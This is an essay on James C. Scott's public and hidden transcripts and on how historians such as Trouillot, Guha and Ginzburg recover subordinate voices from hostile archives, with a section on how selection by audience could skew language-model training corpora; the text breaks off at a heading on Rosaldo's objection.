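# Public and Hidden Transcripts and the Written Record of Subordinate Groups

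## What public and hidden transcripts are

The terms "public transcript" and "hidden transcript" come from James C. Scott (1936–2024), an American political scientist and anthropologist who taught at Yale and spent much of his career studying peasants in Southeast Asia. The public transcript is what powerful people and the people beneath them say and do in each other's presence. The hidden transcript is what either side says and does out of the other's sight. Scott cared most about the hidden transcript of subordinate groups, meaning people who cannot safely defy those with power over them, such as slaves, serfs, tenant farmers, low-caste villagers and colonial subjects. These people defer in public, often elaborately, and clerks, masters and travellers record much of that deference, but hardly anyone records what the same people say about it afterwards among themselves.

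### A village in Kedah

Scott came to the idea through dissatisfaction with his own field. Like many scholars of the Vietnam War years, he had written about peasant rebellion, but by the late 1970s he thought the emphasis on rebellion was misplaced, since rebellions are rare and nearly always fail. He wanted to know what peasants did the rest of the time. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he partly blamed the emphasis on the archives, where peasants appear when they threaten the state and otherwise as statistics on conscription, crops and taxes.

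Between 1978 and 1980, James C. Scott spent fourteen months in a rice-growing village of about seventy households in the Malaysian state of Kedah. He gave it the pseudonym Sedaka. The farmers had begun growing two crops a year in 1972, and in 1976 combine harvesters arrived and eliminated about two thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers. Rich and poor families had many reasons to quarrel, but they mostly kept the peace in public.

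Scott lodged with a well-to-do landlord named Haji Kadir ("Haji" is the title of a man who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca). Villagers addressed him respectfully as "Pak Haji". After a football match in a neighbouring village, Scott's hosts asked where he was staying, and they did not recognise the landlord's name until somebody realised that he must mean "Kadir Ceti". "Ceti" refers to the Chettiars, a moneylending caste from southern India, and the Koran forbids lending at interest. Once people in Sedaka found out that Scott knew the nickname, they also told him that Kadir had taken rice land from borrowers who defaulted and had charged a poor neighbour twenty cents for a coconut. Scott doubted that Kadir had ever heard the nickname. The village's poorest man, Razak, was mockingly called "Tun Razak", after an aristocratic prime minister, and his neighbours used the name to his face.

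The difference arose because the rich of Sedaka needed little from the poor, while a poor man with a good name could expect work, gifts of grain and help when he fell ill from the rich. Razak's brother Hamzah, the man who complained about the coconut, had such a name. He kept it by looking after the prayer house, cooking at feasts and showing his betters a respect he did not always feel.

Scott found that even in their backstage talk, rich and poor in Sedaka largely agreed that the wealthy should be generous and the poor honest and hard-working. They disagreed about the facts of who was really rich, who was stingy, and who shirked. A visitor who heard only the polite public talk would have roughly understood the villagers' principles but learned nothing of their judgment of the landlord.

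### The two transcripts and their audiences

*Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) turned these observations into a general theory, drawing on American slavery, European serfdom, Indian caste and a surprising number of novels. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), grants the novels some value as evidence but thinks they serve mainly to make the idea vivid. His description is fair, because people took care to hide the speech that the theory is about, and its illustrations have to come from whatever sources are available.

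Scott defines the public transcript as "the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate". Horsley (2004), in *Hidden Transcripts and the Arts of Resistance*, a collection of essays that applies Scott to the New Testament, explains that this includes ceremonies, forms of address, public punishments, and the official reasons why some people rule and others obey. The powerful control most of the public transcript. It only has to persuade subordinates that the arrangement is stable and that defiance would be foolish. The elite performs some of it only for itself, to keep up its own courage. Subordinates perform too. The review *The Arts of Resistance* quotes Scott's line "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask", which means that subordinates' performance becomes more stylised as the danger grows.

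The hidden transcript includes acts such as poaching and pilfering as well as words such as grumbling. Under Scott's definition, offstage behaviour may either contradict or confirm what happens in public, so "hidden" describes the audience and does not by itself mean "sincere". Scott also thought that subordinates generally see through the official justification of their position, disagreeing with the Marxist tradition in which they come to believe it. That claim is separate from the definition and needs its own evidence.

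Powerful people also have a hidden transcript, made up of what they say about their rule in private but would not say in front of the people they govern. Horsley therefore advises historians to ask whether each source belongs to the public transcript, the hidden transcript of the subordinate, or the hidden transcript of the dominant. He suggests that the autobiography of Josephus, the first-century Jewish historian, may be an example of the last. Elites write letters, minutes and memoirs, so their private talk is far more likely to survive than a slave's.

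Scott thought that subordinates need two things to talk freely: a place their superiors cannot easily watch, and the company of close confidants who live under the same power. He called such settings protected social sites. American slaves had "hush arbors", secluded spots for secret worship, which they had to struggle to keep. Peasants often had a whole village that the lord's men seldom entered except to collect what was owed. Horsley also stresses the role of people who carried the talk from place to place, often displaced or marginal people who had less to fear from a landlord. As the talk spread and was repeated, one person's private fury turned into phrases and stories that a whole group could share.

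Subordinates also hold power over one another, and this shapes what they say in protected sites. Scott gave examples in *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups*, a chapter of the 1990 book. Prisoners beat informers, and factory workers censure a colleague who makes the rest look bad by working too fast. Slaves admired a successful theft from the master and despised anyone who reported it. A slave who thought the master a decent man might have had good reason to keep quiet about it in the quarters. Scott felt a similar pressure in Sedaka, where he held his opinions back so often to stay neutral that he felt he was developing a hidden transcript of his own. Every audience exerts this pressure, even one of equals, which makes it harder to treat offstage talk as the plain truth.

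### Four kinds of political speech

Scott sorted the political speech of subordinate groups into four kinds. In the safest kind, people hold the elite to its flattering image of itself. If a landlord wants to be seen as generous and devout, for example, a labourer who wants the customary gift of rice after the harvest can remind him what devout men do. Such appeals can win real concessions. But they read exactly like loyalty, so someone who later finds one in a file cannot tell from the words whether the petitioner believed any of them.

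Then there is offstage talk, the hidden transcript proper, to which "Kadir Ceti" belongs.

Disguised speech lies between the public and hidden transcripts. People utter it in public, but, as Scott observed in his 1989 article *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, they disguise either the message or themselves. Everyone knows who is telling a folktale about Brer Rabbit, the trickster of American slave stories, but the teller can always insist that it is only about a rabbit. Arsonists in eighteenth-century France used stock phrases such as "I will light your pipe", which the farmer understood as a threat but the speaker could deny was one. The English farm labourers of the 1830s who marched under the name of Captain Swing instead disguised themselves, coming at night with torches and plainly demanding that farmers destroy their threshing machines.

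The last kind is open rupture, when someone declares the hidden transcript openly to those in power. Scott's chapter on infrapolitics gives an example from eighteenth-century England, where the Crown and the great landowners had outlawed much of the hunting and wood-gathering that villagers regarded as their right. Villagers kept poaching on a vast scale but said almost nothing in public to defend it. Two convicted deer-stealers, with nothing left to lose, declared shortly before their hanging that deer were wild animals, which poor people had as much right to take as rich ones. Authorities usually repress such declarations swiftly, and when they don't, others tend to follow.

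The four kinds do not survive equally well. Officials file petitions, people retell folktales for generations, and reporters record gallows speeches. Offstage talk is lost once the people who heard it forget it, unless someone like Scott was there to write it down.

### Infrapolitics and the missing tithe

Much of what subordinate groups do about their grievances is action rather than speech. Scott coined the word "infrapolitics" for low-profile resistance that people design to escape notice, such as foot-dragging, desertion, pilfering, squatting, feigned ignorance and rumour. The word alludes to infrared light, which is invisible, and to infrastructure, because he believed that open political movements rest on this quieter activity. Infrapolitics has no membership lists, manifestos or leaders to arrest, and Scott wrote that its logic is "to leave few traces in the wake of its passage".

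Some of these acts may not be political. A man who takes a sack of his master's grain may simply be hungry. Scott's definition of resistance requires an intention to reduce or refuse the claims of a superior class, and he admitted that intention is hard to prove when people have strong reasons to hide it. He could ask people in Malaysia what they thought, but he had to infer the opinions of England's poachers from what they did.

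The 1989 article describes how Malaysian farmers evaded the *zakat*, the Islamic tithe, a tenth of the gross harvest that goes in principle to charity and religious education. Until 1960 people in Kedah gave it locally and voluntarily. After that the provincial authorities took over collection and required farmers to register their acreage and yields. Some farmers never registered. Others declared less land or a smaller crop than they had, and the bolder ones then delivered less rice than they owed even on the false declaration. Farmers gave the worst rice available, which was damp, sprouting, or bulked out with straw and stones.

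In a local sample that Scott thought was probably representative, farmers owed a tithe of ten per cent of their rice but delivered on average less than a fifth of that. Nobody rioted, demonstrated or sent a petition. Farmers had no reason to protest against a tax they were already mostly avoiding, and it was safer to leave it officially in place than to challenge it openly. The authorities also kept quiet, because prosecuting thousands of farmers would have lost the ruling party Muslim votes and governments seldom want to publicize that people are ignoring them.

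Now suppose that a historian a century later has only the tithe office's books, which list registered farmers and their rice deliveries each season and contain no complaints. The historian might reasonably conclude that the farmers accepted the tithe as a religious duty and the state as its proper collector. A more suspicious colleague might compare the receipts with an independent estimate of the harvest and discover that most of the rice owed is missing. But the colleague could then make a different mistake about the farmers' values, concluding that they were greedy or cared little for Islamic charity.

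Scott had evidence against both readings. People in the villages he studied unanimously and vehemently opposed the official tithe, and they explained why readily enough to a foreigner who lived among them. They objected that landlords who did not farm, businessmen, officials and growers of other crops paid nothing, that the weighing was irregular, and that not one sack had ever come back to the village for the poor. Most of them still gave private tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest labourers. They appear to have believed in the tithe but thought the state was abusing it.

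The private gifts do not quite prove the point. A gift to a neighbour or a labourer earns goodwill, and *Weapons of the Weak* shows how much a reputation mattered in Sedaka. But greed alone would not explain why the complaints were so specific about who paid and where the rice went. Someone who could sit and talk with the farmers could learn what they valued, but almost none of it would have reached the tithe office's books.

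### From archives to language models

An archive is a collection of records that an institution or family has kept, usually for its own business: tax rolls, court files, estate accounts, correspondence. People had reasons to write each item and to keep it. Scott pointed out that peasants who evade a tax succeed to the extent that they stay out of such records. A corpus is a body of text gathered for study or for training a language model. It may include digitised archives, but the corpora used to train today's large language models consist mostly of web pages, along with books, articles and computer code.

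A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split the corpus into words and fragments of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragments that actually came next. The procedure has no label for sincerity, so it treats a tenant's flattering letter to a landlord and the same tenant's joke about him to a friend alike, as text to predict. A model can learn that people write differently to landlords and to friends only if the corpus contains enough of both kinds of writing, or enough writing that describes the difference.

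In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings that people or other models give to its replies, or on written principles. This can change a good deal about how a model answers, including how readily it takes a polite letter at face value, but it cannot recover conversations that nobody recorded.

Some hidden talk does get into print. Scott published Kadir's nickname in *Weapons of the Weak*, and anyone who reads the book, or trains a model on it, has access to a little of what the poor of Sedaka said when their landlord was out of earshot. However, Scott was an outsider, and he selected what to include. He tape-recorded only formal speeches by visitors and otherwise worked from fragmentary notes that he made during conversations or just after them.

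People disagree about how much of the hidden transcript survives in archives, on the web and in the text that trains language models, and what readers and models misunderstand about the values of less powerful people as a result. One view is that the written record is mainly the public transcript, so readers and models learn mostly deference from it. Many historians hold that a careful reader can find dissent even in the files of the police, judges and masters who were trying to suppress it. Other scholars deny that the deference hides a truer voice, since power also shapes what people want, believe and say to one another. Some hold that hidden talk should not be collected, because the people who hid it had their reasons and because, as Scott argued in his later work on states, making people easier to see also makes them easier to rule.

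## The view that the written record is mainly the public transcript

People who take this view think that what gets written down depends on the audience. For most of history, landlords, officials and employers did much of the writing and decided what to keep, and they could record only what reached them, which was mostly the public transcript. Archives therefore contain many petitions, receipts and respectful answers, and a reader who treats them as a fair sample will overestimate how much tenants admired their landlords. Much the same is true of the web, and therefore of the text used to train language models.

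### Who leaves paper behind

Infrapolitics leaves few traces, whereas groups that openly oppose the powerful write manifestos and minutes and give journalists and the police something to report. As a result, the records show peasants complying in quiet years, interrupted by uprisings. Scott thought this was one reason scholars had long pictured peasants as a class that swung between passivity and brief, futile rage.

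The view that the written record is mainly the public transcript needs a small correction, because archives document plenty of open rebellion as well as deference. They lack the grumbling and cheating that fall between the two.

Quiet resistance can also falsify the records that do exist. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Hungarian peasants had to deliver crops to the state at prices the state set. Whenever land changed hands, through inheritance or transfer to a cooperative, a little of it was left off the register. By 1954, on one estimate that Scott cites, 1.3 million acres of arable land were missing from the register as a result. Villagers also forged birth certificates to make people look older than 65, which reduced the quota, and local officials helped them because a smaller quota was easier to meet. A historian who trusted these records would underestimate the amount of land, overestimate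 the number of old people, and see no sign that anybody objected.

### Trouillot's four moments

Scott mostly explains why resisters leave few traces. The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, was more interested in what happens to traces afterwards. Trouillot distinguished four moments at which silence enters history:

- the making of sources, when somebody notes one occurrence and ignores another
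- the making of archives, when institutions collect and sort the sources
- the making of narratives, when writers retrieve some of the facts and leave the rest
- the judgment of significance, when people decide in retrospect what mattered

He warned that the moments overlap and are tools for analysis, not a description of how anyone writes a particular history. He separated them because different silences need different remedies.

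His main example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born slave, probably from the Congo, in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. Sans Souci commanded rebels from the first months of the 1791 slave uprising, which ended with Haitian independence in 1804. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army with secret instructions to restore slavery, and the colony's leading black generals, including Henry Christophe, surrendered and fought for the French for several months. Sans Souci deserted within weeks and nearly turned the war in the north against the French. When the generals changed sides again, he refused to serve under them because he doubted their commitment to freedom. Christophe invited him to a meeting, where Christophe's soldiers bayoneted him to death. Christophe later became king and built a palace named Sans Souci close to the spot.

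Trouillot found silences at every stage in the production of history. Planters in the Caribbean often did not register a slave's baby if they expected it to die. They wanted to avoid an entry they might soon have to cancel, which was bad bookkeeping, and were not trying to hide anything. The papers that the French commander Rochambeau preserved contain more than fifty entries on the minor French general Fressinet, eleven on Christophe and one on Sans Souci. Printed works had mentioned Sans Souci's rank and his role in the uprising since the late eighteenth century, yet historians usually mentioned him only briefly, often without his rank or first name. As for significance, several foreign writers decided that the palace of Sans Souci took its name from Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. Educated Haitians knew about Colonel Sans Souci but preferred not to dwell on a war among black commanders.

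The case of Sans Souci is good evidence that the written record depends on who keeps papers, since the French lost the war and still filled the files. It is weaker evidence for the view about deference, because nobody mistook Sans Souci for a loyal servant, and one of the people who silenced him was a black king who had himself fought the French. The case shows that the record can leave out how important a subordinate person was, but showing that it misrepresents what subordinate people thought requires comparing what they said to different listeners.

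Trouillot also doubted that historians could solve the problem just by gathering more facts. He thought new sources were useful, but he had told the colonel's story entirely from material already in print.

### From the archive to the training corpus

In *A few notes on the scalar foundations of foundation models*, Dhaliwal (2026) calls today's large general-purpose models "big archival projects", because their makers collect and transform material for uses nobody has yet specified. Trouillot's moments fit the comparison fairly well. People post some things and not others, developers crawl and filter the web, a model generates an answer, and a user decides whether the answer represents what people think.

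The best-known early statement of the problem is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which argued that a huge corpus isn't necessarily diverse, because each stage of collecting text from the web leaves some people out. Internet users are younger and richer than the world's population. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. Some Twitter users who received death threats had their accounts suspended, while those who sent the threats kept theirs. Older people who blogged about age discrimination were less likely to end up in a corpus, because crawlers find pages through links and few sites linked to their blogs. Filtering leaves out still more. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that most automated filters were more likely to keep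 mainstream white English than African American Language.

Bender and colleagues also noted that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protest and cover dramatic or violent events. A model trained on the news could therefore pick up something like the old picture of the peasantry as quiet for years and then suddenly violent.

Most of this concerns who gets to speak. The argument from public transcripts adds a second kind of selection, in what people say, which would remain even if every social group wrote its share of the web. A warehouse worker who posts under her own name, where her manager can read it, counts as one worker in the corpus, but she may be writing what she wants her manager to see. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's position as something its makers and users build up in layers, starting with the corpus. If so, the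 first layer consists of positions that people took in writing, and some of those people privately held different ones.

Censored text offers a partial test. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government regularly blocks. They trained a set of word embeddings on each. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom, collective action and events in Chinese history. Fear of the authorities probably explains part of the difference, but editors of a blocked site may also hold different opinions from editors of a permitted one.

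Power-holders also add text of their own. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence through web crawls of the kind developers use for training. In several languages with little text online, these outlets supplied a substantial share of the crawled text. The highest share was 17.8 per cent, for Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China. That figure includes any government's outlets, so it doesn't isolate Beijing's share.

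Gaps in older archives also become gaps in the corpus, because a document has to survive, reach an archive and be chosen for scanning before it can be included. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) used a collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and testimony, partly because it included interviews and trial transcripts that had never circulated widely, so models were less likely to have been trained on them. The paper notes that historical documents about Black life are scarcer in digital collections than they should be.

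Rulers can suffer from these gaps too. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute relays the argument that authoritarian states suppress the behaviour that an AI system could use to learn to predict unrest.

One recent source, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), partly counters this view. It expects elite ways of writing to dominate training data, but it also observes that the web samples society more broadly than the news archives of the 1980s, which developers long used to train systems that summarise text. A tenant farmer today may own a phone, though that does not settle what he writes on it or for whom.

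### A village with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers makes the size of the effect easier to see. Tenants in a village make 1,000 remarks about their landlord. They make 300 in front of him, of which 10 per cent are critical, and 700 among themselves, of which 80 per cent are critical. Writing preserves 20 per cent of the remarks made in front of the landlord, whose clerk is often in the room, and 1 per cent of the rest.

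| | Before the landlord | Among tenants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Critical remarks | 30 | 560 | 590 (59%) |
| Remarks in writing | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| Critical remarks in writing | 6 | 5.6 | 11.6 (17%) |

In the example, criticism makes up 59 per cent of what the tenants said but about 17 per cent of what survives. This is so even though nobody lied or destroyed a document, and critical and polite remarks had the same chance of survival within each setting.

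If archivists find twice as much of everything, the rates rise to 40 and 2 per cent. The record grows from 67 remarks to 134, and critical remarks grow from 11.6 to 23.2, so criticism still makes up 17 per cent of the record. If instead only the second rate rises, from 1 to 5 per cent, the record grows to 95 remarks, and criticism makes up about 36 per cent of it.

The reason is that only the ratio of the two rates matters. Call it *k*: the chance that a remark among tenants survives, divided by the chance that a remark to the landlord does. Then

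critical share of the record = (30 + 560*k*) / (300 + 700*k*)

and the size of the record doesn't appear. In the original village *k* is 1/20. Criticism reaches half of the record only when *k* is about 0.57, and the record matches the truth only when *k* is 1. A larger corpus does not cure selection by audience unless the additional text comes disproportionately from talk among equals.

*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on language models as tools for social research, likens their tilt towards views that circulate widely online to a faulty sampling frame, the list from which a pollster draws names. Pollsters can often correct a known fault by weighting. A historian who knew both survival rates and the audience for each surviving remark could count every remark among tenants a hundred times and every remark to the landlord five times, and would recover the original 59 per cent.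 But nobody knows these rates for a real village. Outsiders can't work out the equivalent rates for most commercial models either, because developers no longer publish what the training data contains, as *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out.

### What a larger corpus can do

A larger corpus can still help. If the text contains clues about who was listening, a model doesn't have to average everything together, and it would learn more about how tenants talk among themselves from fourteen backstage remarks than from seven.

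Scale helps less when someone asks what the tenants thought of their landlord, because the question contains no clue about which audience to imitate.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of image captions and how this affects models that combine images and text. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium, for example, writes "at the game today!" and doesn't count the 37 people in it. The researchers estimated that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a web-scale collection of captioned images, actually described where things were in relation to each other. Models did badly at reasoning about these relations, and more data, larger models and captions translated from other languages didn't fix this. Asking for the missing information worked better. Caption writers given more demanding instructions produced two to three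 times as many descriptions of number and position for the same images.

The parallel between caption writers and tenants is loose, because tenants omit what is dangerous to say rather than what is obvious. A researcher can tell an annotator to count the people in a photograph, but a tenant asked about his landlord has reason to be guarded with the researcher too.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples did not weaken a model's associations between gender and occupation, but helped languages with little text online more than those with plenty. This fits the invented village, where doubling the record added examples of rare speech without changing the proportions. Text written by models may not add even those examples. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that omissions could become permanent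 as developers retrain models on AI-generated material.

### What the view has to show

The arithmetic does not prove anything about a real village. The view is right about a particular group only if its members speak differently among themselves than in front of their superiors. If the invented tenants had been critical 59 per cent of the time in both settings, 59 per cent of the record would be critical too, however unequal the survival rates. Researchers have measured differences between what people say in different settings, notably in interviews with former slaves, whose answers varied with the interviewer.

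The view also requires that little offstage talk gets into writing. Diarists, novelists, court clerks and anonymous posters all record some of it, and Ranajit Guha, a historian of peasant revolts in colonial India, argued that even hostile official records reveal what rebels wanted. The talk that gets recorded may not be representative. Suppose a police spy in the invented village writes down another 100 critical remarks and no compliments. Criticism then rises to about 67 per cent of the record, more than its true share. The view should therefore hold best where the authorities wanted rents and taxes and had no interest in complaints, and worst where a nervous government paid people to listen.

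## The view that suppressed voices can be recovered from hostile sources

Governments that pay informers also have clerks write down what the informers hear. Many historians think these files contain more of the hidden transcript than anyone meant to record. These historians read against the grain, which means using a source to learn what its author did not intend to say, especially about people the author was policing or ruling. For example, a court clerk records an interrogation so that judges can convict somebody, but in doing so the clerk also writes down the prisoner's answers.

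Few historians spell the technique out as a procedure, but most of them do roughly this:

1. Find out who wrote the document, for whom, and what they wanted from it.
2. Separate what the author reports from what the author thinks about it.
3. Look for details that did nothing for the author's purpose, since the author had no motive to invent them.
4. Compare the document with others whose authors did not copy from it.
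5. State which conclusions are still conjecture.

### Guha and the prose of counter-insurgency

Ranajit Guha founded *Subaltern Studies*, a series of volumes on South Asian history. In this writing, a subaltern is a person outside the structures through which the powerful hear people. Guha defined the term more simply, as everyone in India outside the elite.

Guha, in *The Prose of Counter-Insurgency* (1983), asked why histories of peasant revolts under British rule contained so little about what the rebels thought. Writers compared the revolts to storms, earthquakes and epidemics, or explained them as a reflex response to hunger. *Las voces de la historia y otros estudios subalternos*, a Spanish selection of Guha's work, contains this essay and another in which he counted at least 110 known revolts in 117 years. He argued that peasants had too much to lose to rebel without deliberating first.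 Before the major revolts, they had tried petitions or delegations, or their leaders had met to weigh the risks, sometimes at great length.

Guha sorted the writing about these revolts by its distance from the events. Primary discourse is what officials, soldiers, planters, missionaries and landlords wrote at the time for administrative use. Secondary discourse is the memoirs and histories that officials later wrote for the public. Tertiary discourse is the work of later historians, most of whom held no official post.

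Guha found that bias in accounts of revolts mostly changed form, rather than fading, with distance from the events. J. C. Price, an official writing in 1874 about a revolt of 1799, thought that catching a rebel would have been better sport than catching a bear. W. W. Hunter, another official, respected the Santals, a tribal people of eastern India who rose in 1855, and blamed their revolt on real abuses by moneylenders and landlords. But he wrote partly to teach officials how to govern such people, and looked forward to their labouring on railways and tea plantations. The left-wing historian Suprakash Ray wanted the Santals to win and made them forerunners of the independence movement. Guha complained that all of these writers had put the rebels into a story about something else. Lal, a historian of India, calls Guha's book the most insightful on the subject, "if not always compelling".

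### A letter about Titu Mir

One of Guha's worked examples is a letter that Colonel Casement, a military secretary to the government in Calcutta, wrote to the army on 10 November 1831. Titu Mir, a Muslim preacher, was leading peasants in the nearby district of Barasat against the *zamindars*, the landlords who collected rent under British rule. Casement wrote that fanatical insurgents were committing atrocities against the inhabitants and had driven off the force that the local authorities sent to arrest them. He passed on orders for a battalion of infantry, some artillery and thirteen cavalrymen.

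Casement wanted troops to move, so he had to justify sending them and had no reason to explain why the peasants were angry. Without his judgments, all that is left in the letter is a report that armed men had gathered and beaten a local force, and that the army was coming.

Guha concentrated on the judgments. He paired each official label with the description that someone on the rebels' side might have given. He did the same with a July 1855 letter from W. C. Taylor, a railway employee who feared that the Santals were about to murder him. The last two rows of the table come from Taylor's letter.

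| Official label | Guha's reversal |
|---|---|
| Insurgents | Peasants |
| Fanatic | Islamic puritan |
| Atrocities against the inhabitants | Resistance to oppression |
| Defiance of the state | Revolt against the landlords |
| Disturbance of the public peace | Struggle for a better order |
| Intention to attack | Intention to punish oppressors |
| One of their gods will reign | Santal self-government |

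The table shows how much opinion Casement put into an order about troop movements. It is weaker evidence about Titu Mir's followers, because reversing a label requires no knowledge of the people it describes. "Islamic puritan" improves on "fanatic" only because other sources describe what Titu Mir preached. "Resistance to oppression" leaves open whether the inhabitants were harmed, and some of them may have been as poor as the rebels.

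Stray details add little here. Casement expected the soldiers to need no more ammunition than their pouches and two carts could hold, so the government evidently foresaw a short campaign. Other documents are more helpful, showing that Titu Mir's followers had earlier sent petitions and delegations seeking redress, and that the authorities had known about his preaching but thought it unimportant. Twelve days after Casement's letter, the judicial department called for a full investigation of the rebels' motives to prevent a repetition. Officials had their own reasons for wanting to know what rebels thought, which is why their archives hold so much about the people they were fighting.

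### The Santal prisoners

The method works better on the Santal revolt, because officials filed several statements by the rebels along with their own letters. Taylor heard on 7 July 1855 that one of the Santals' gods had taken human form and meant to rule that part of India. A week later a follower named Balai Majhi stated that he had come to plunder. He said the leaders, Sidu and Kanu, had told everyone that nobody could stop them because their god had ordered it. In a proclamation, the leaders announced that the reign of truth had begun and set the rent at one anna for a bullock plough and two for a buffalo plough.

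After their capture, both leaders told interrogators that the god had visited them. Sidu added that the headmen had met on his veranda for two months, complaining that a local official and a police officer ignored them. Kanu complained that moneylenders took twenty for every one they lent.

In 1856 a hostile article in the *Calcutta Review* dismissed such stories as absurdities devised to keep up the mob's spirits. Ray, who was on the rebels' side, agreed that the leaders had made them up, though in a good cause. Guha thought both writers were refusing to take religious peasants seriously. He pointed out that men facing execution had little use for propaganda when they spoke to hostile interrogators in an army camp.

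That is a good argument, but Guha also made a bad one when he claimed that, by all accounts, the Santals had not learned to lie. Many of those accounts came from colonial writers such as Hunter, who liked to contrast honest Santals with grasping Hindus. A historian who distrusts officials' descriptions of peasants as fanatics should also distrust their claim that a tribe was incapable of deceit.

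The agreement between several documents is better evidence than the Santals' supposed honesty. The accounts also differ in small ways, which suggests that nobody wrote them to match. The *Calcutta Review* gave the god ten fingers on each hand and Kanu gave him five, while Sidu mentioned two other visitors with six fingers each. Kanu also had to explain a failed prophecy. The god had promised that the soldiers' guns would fire water, but about eighty Santals died, which Kanu blamed on some offence his men had committed.

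It is reasonable to conclude that the leaders believed they had divine orders and that they also had specific complaints about debt, rent and the police. The beliefs of their thousands of followers are still conjecture, and the one follower quoted here mentioned plunder first. Guha himself thought historians could never fully reconstruct a past consciousness and should aim for a close approximation.

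### Ginzburg and the puzzled inquisitor

The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg studied the records of the Inquisition, the Catholic Church's courts for heresy. In the archive of Friuli, northeast of Venice, he had only a vague inventory of some 150 volumes of trials, and he told Serious Science that he simply picked numbers and ordered those volumes. In one of them, an inquisitor asked a young peasant, "Are you a benandante?" Ginzburg did not know the word. The peasant said he was not one, but that people used the name for those born in a caul, a piece of the birth membrane that sometimes covers a baby's head.

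The *benandanti* ("those who go doing good") told the inquisitors that four times a year their spirits left their bodies at night to fight witches for the harvest. *The Night Battles*, a London Review of Books review of the English translation of Ginzburg's 1966 book on them, mentions that one of the risks was that the spirit could never get back in if anyone turned the sleeping body over or looked at it for too long.

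The inquisitors expected witches to confess to a pact with the devil and attendance at a nocturnal assembly. Peasants who said they fought for the crops didn't fit this pattern, so the inquisitors kept asking what the word "benandanti" meant. In his essay "The Inquisitor as Anthropologist", Ginzburg argued that this puzzlement is the evidence. A historian learns mostly about the judge from answers that echo his questions, but a prisoner whose answers don't fit the questions has probably brought in something from outside the courtroom.

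Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 60 per cent of prisoners who believe they attended a witches' assembly confess to it, and that 50 per cent of prisoners who don't believe they did also confess under pressure. A confession then favours real belief by only 60 to 50. Now suppose that 30 per cent of real benandanti describe the battles for the harvest, but only 1 per cent of other prisoners would come up with such a story. The story then favours real belief by 30 to 1, even though the judge and the threat are the same.

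Trial records are weaker evidence of what defendants believed once the judge knows the story. An inquisitor who opens with "Are you a benandante?" has already supplied the word, so the earliest trials are better evidence than the later ones. The trials ran from 1575 to 1676, and the inquisitors' pressure had effects over that period. Wesche Lira, in *Carlos Ginzburg's Historiographic Battle*, describes how they forced the benandanti's beliefs into their own scheme.

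Ginzburg's best-known book, *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976), is about Domenico Scandella, a Friulian miller known as Menocchio, whom the Inquisition arrested in 1584. Menocchio told his judges that the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms out of milk, and that the angels were worms that had appeared in it. Ginzburg compared Menocchio's accounts of books he had read with the books themselves, and found that he regularly transformed what he read. Ginzburg attributed the difference to an old oral peasant culture.

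Menocchio's misreadings are much better established than the explanation for them. He said his opinions came out of his own head, and some of his neighbours testified against him. He might have drawn on peasant tradition or on learned ideas picked up in conversation, or he might just have been unusual. The historian Paola Zambelli thought some of his ideas resembled the philosophy then current at the University of Padua.

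### Pardon letters and the officials' own doubts

Some hostile or semi-official sources let subordinates tell their own story. Natalie Zemon Davis's *Fiction in the Archives* (1987) examines one kind, the requests for a royal pardon made by people who had killed somebody in sixteenth-century France. The petitioner told the story to a notary, who put it into proper form, and a court then questioned the petitioner about it. Christiansen's *Construction and Consumption of the Past* (1988) discusses Davis's earlier work alongside Ginzburg's as part of a "little history" of ordinary people's daily lives and ideas.

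Davis studied the invention itself rather than trying to strip it away to reach the facts. A killer had to persuade the king that the death came from self-defence, accident or sudden anger, so petitioners dwelt on the insult that started the quarrel and the knife that happened to be at hand. These letters belong to the public transcript. They show what a peasant or craftsman expected a king to forgive and how well he could tell a story, but not whether he was sorry.

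In *Along the Archival Grain* (2009), Ann Laura Stoler argued that historians often read sources against the grain too soon, assuming they already knew what colonial officials believed. She read the files of the Dutch East Indies along the grain, paying attention to the officials' own categories, worries and abandoned plans, and found a good deal of confusion. After attackers killed a planter's wife and children in Sumatra in 1876, for instance, officials disagreed about whether to blame the planters' treatment of their workers or the rebels in nearby Aceh.

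Her argument complicates Guha's table, which gives the officials a single settled vocabulary. Before reversing a word such as "fanatic", a historian should check whether the officials agreed on it. If they disagreed, the word may record somebody's guess or a quarrel between departments, and reveal little about the rebels.

### Rosaldo's objection

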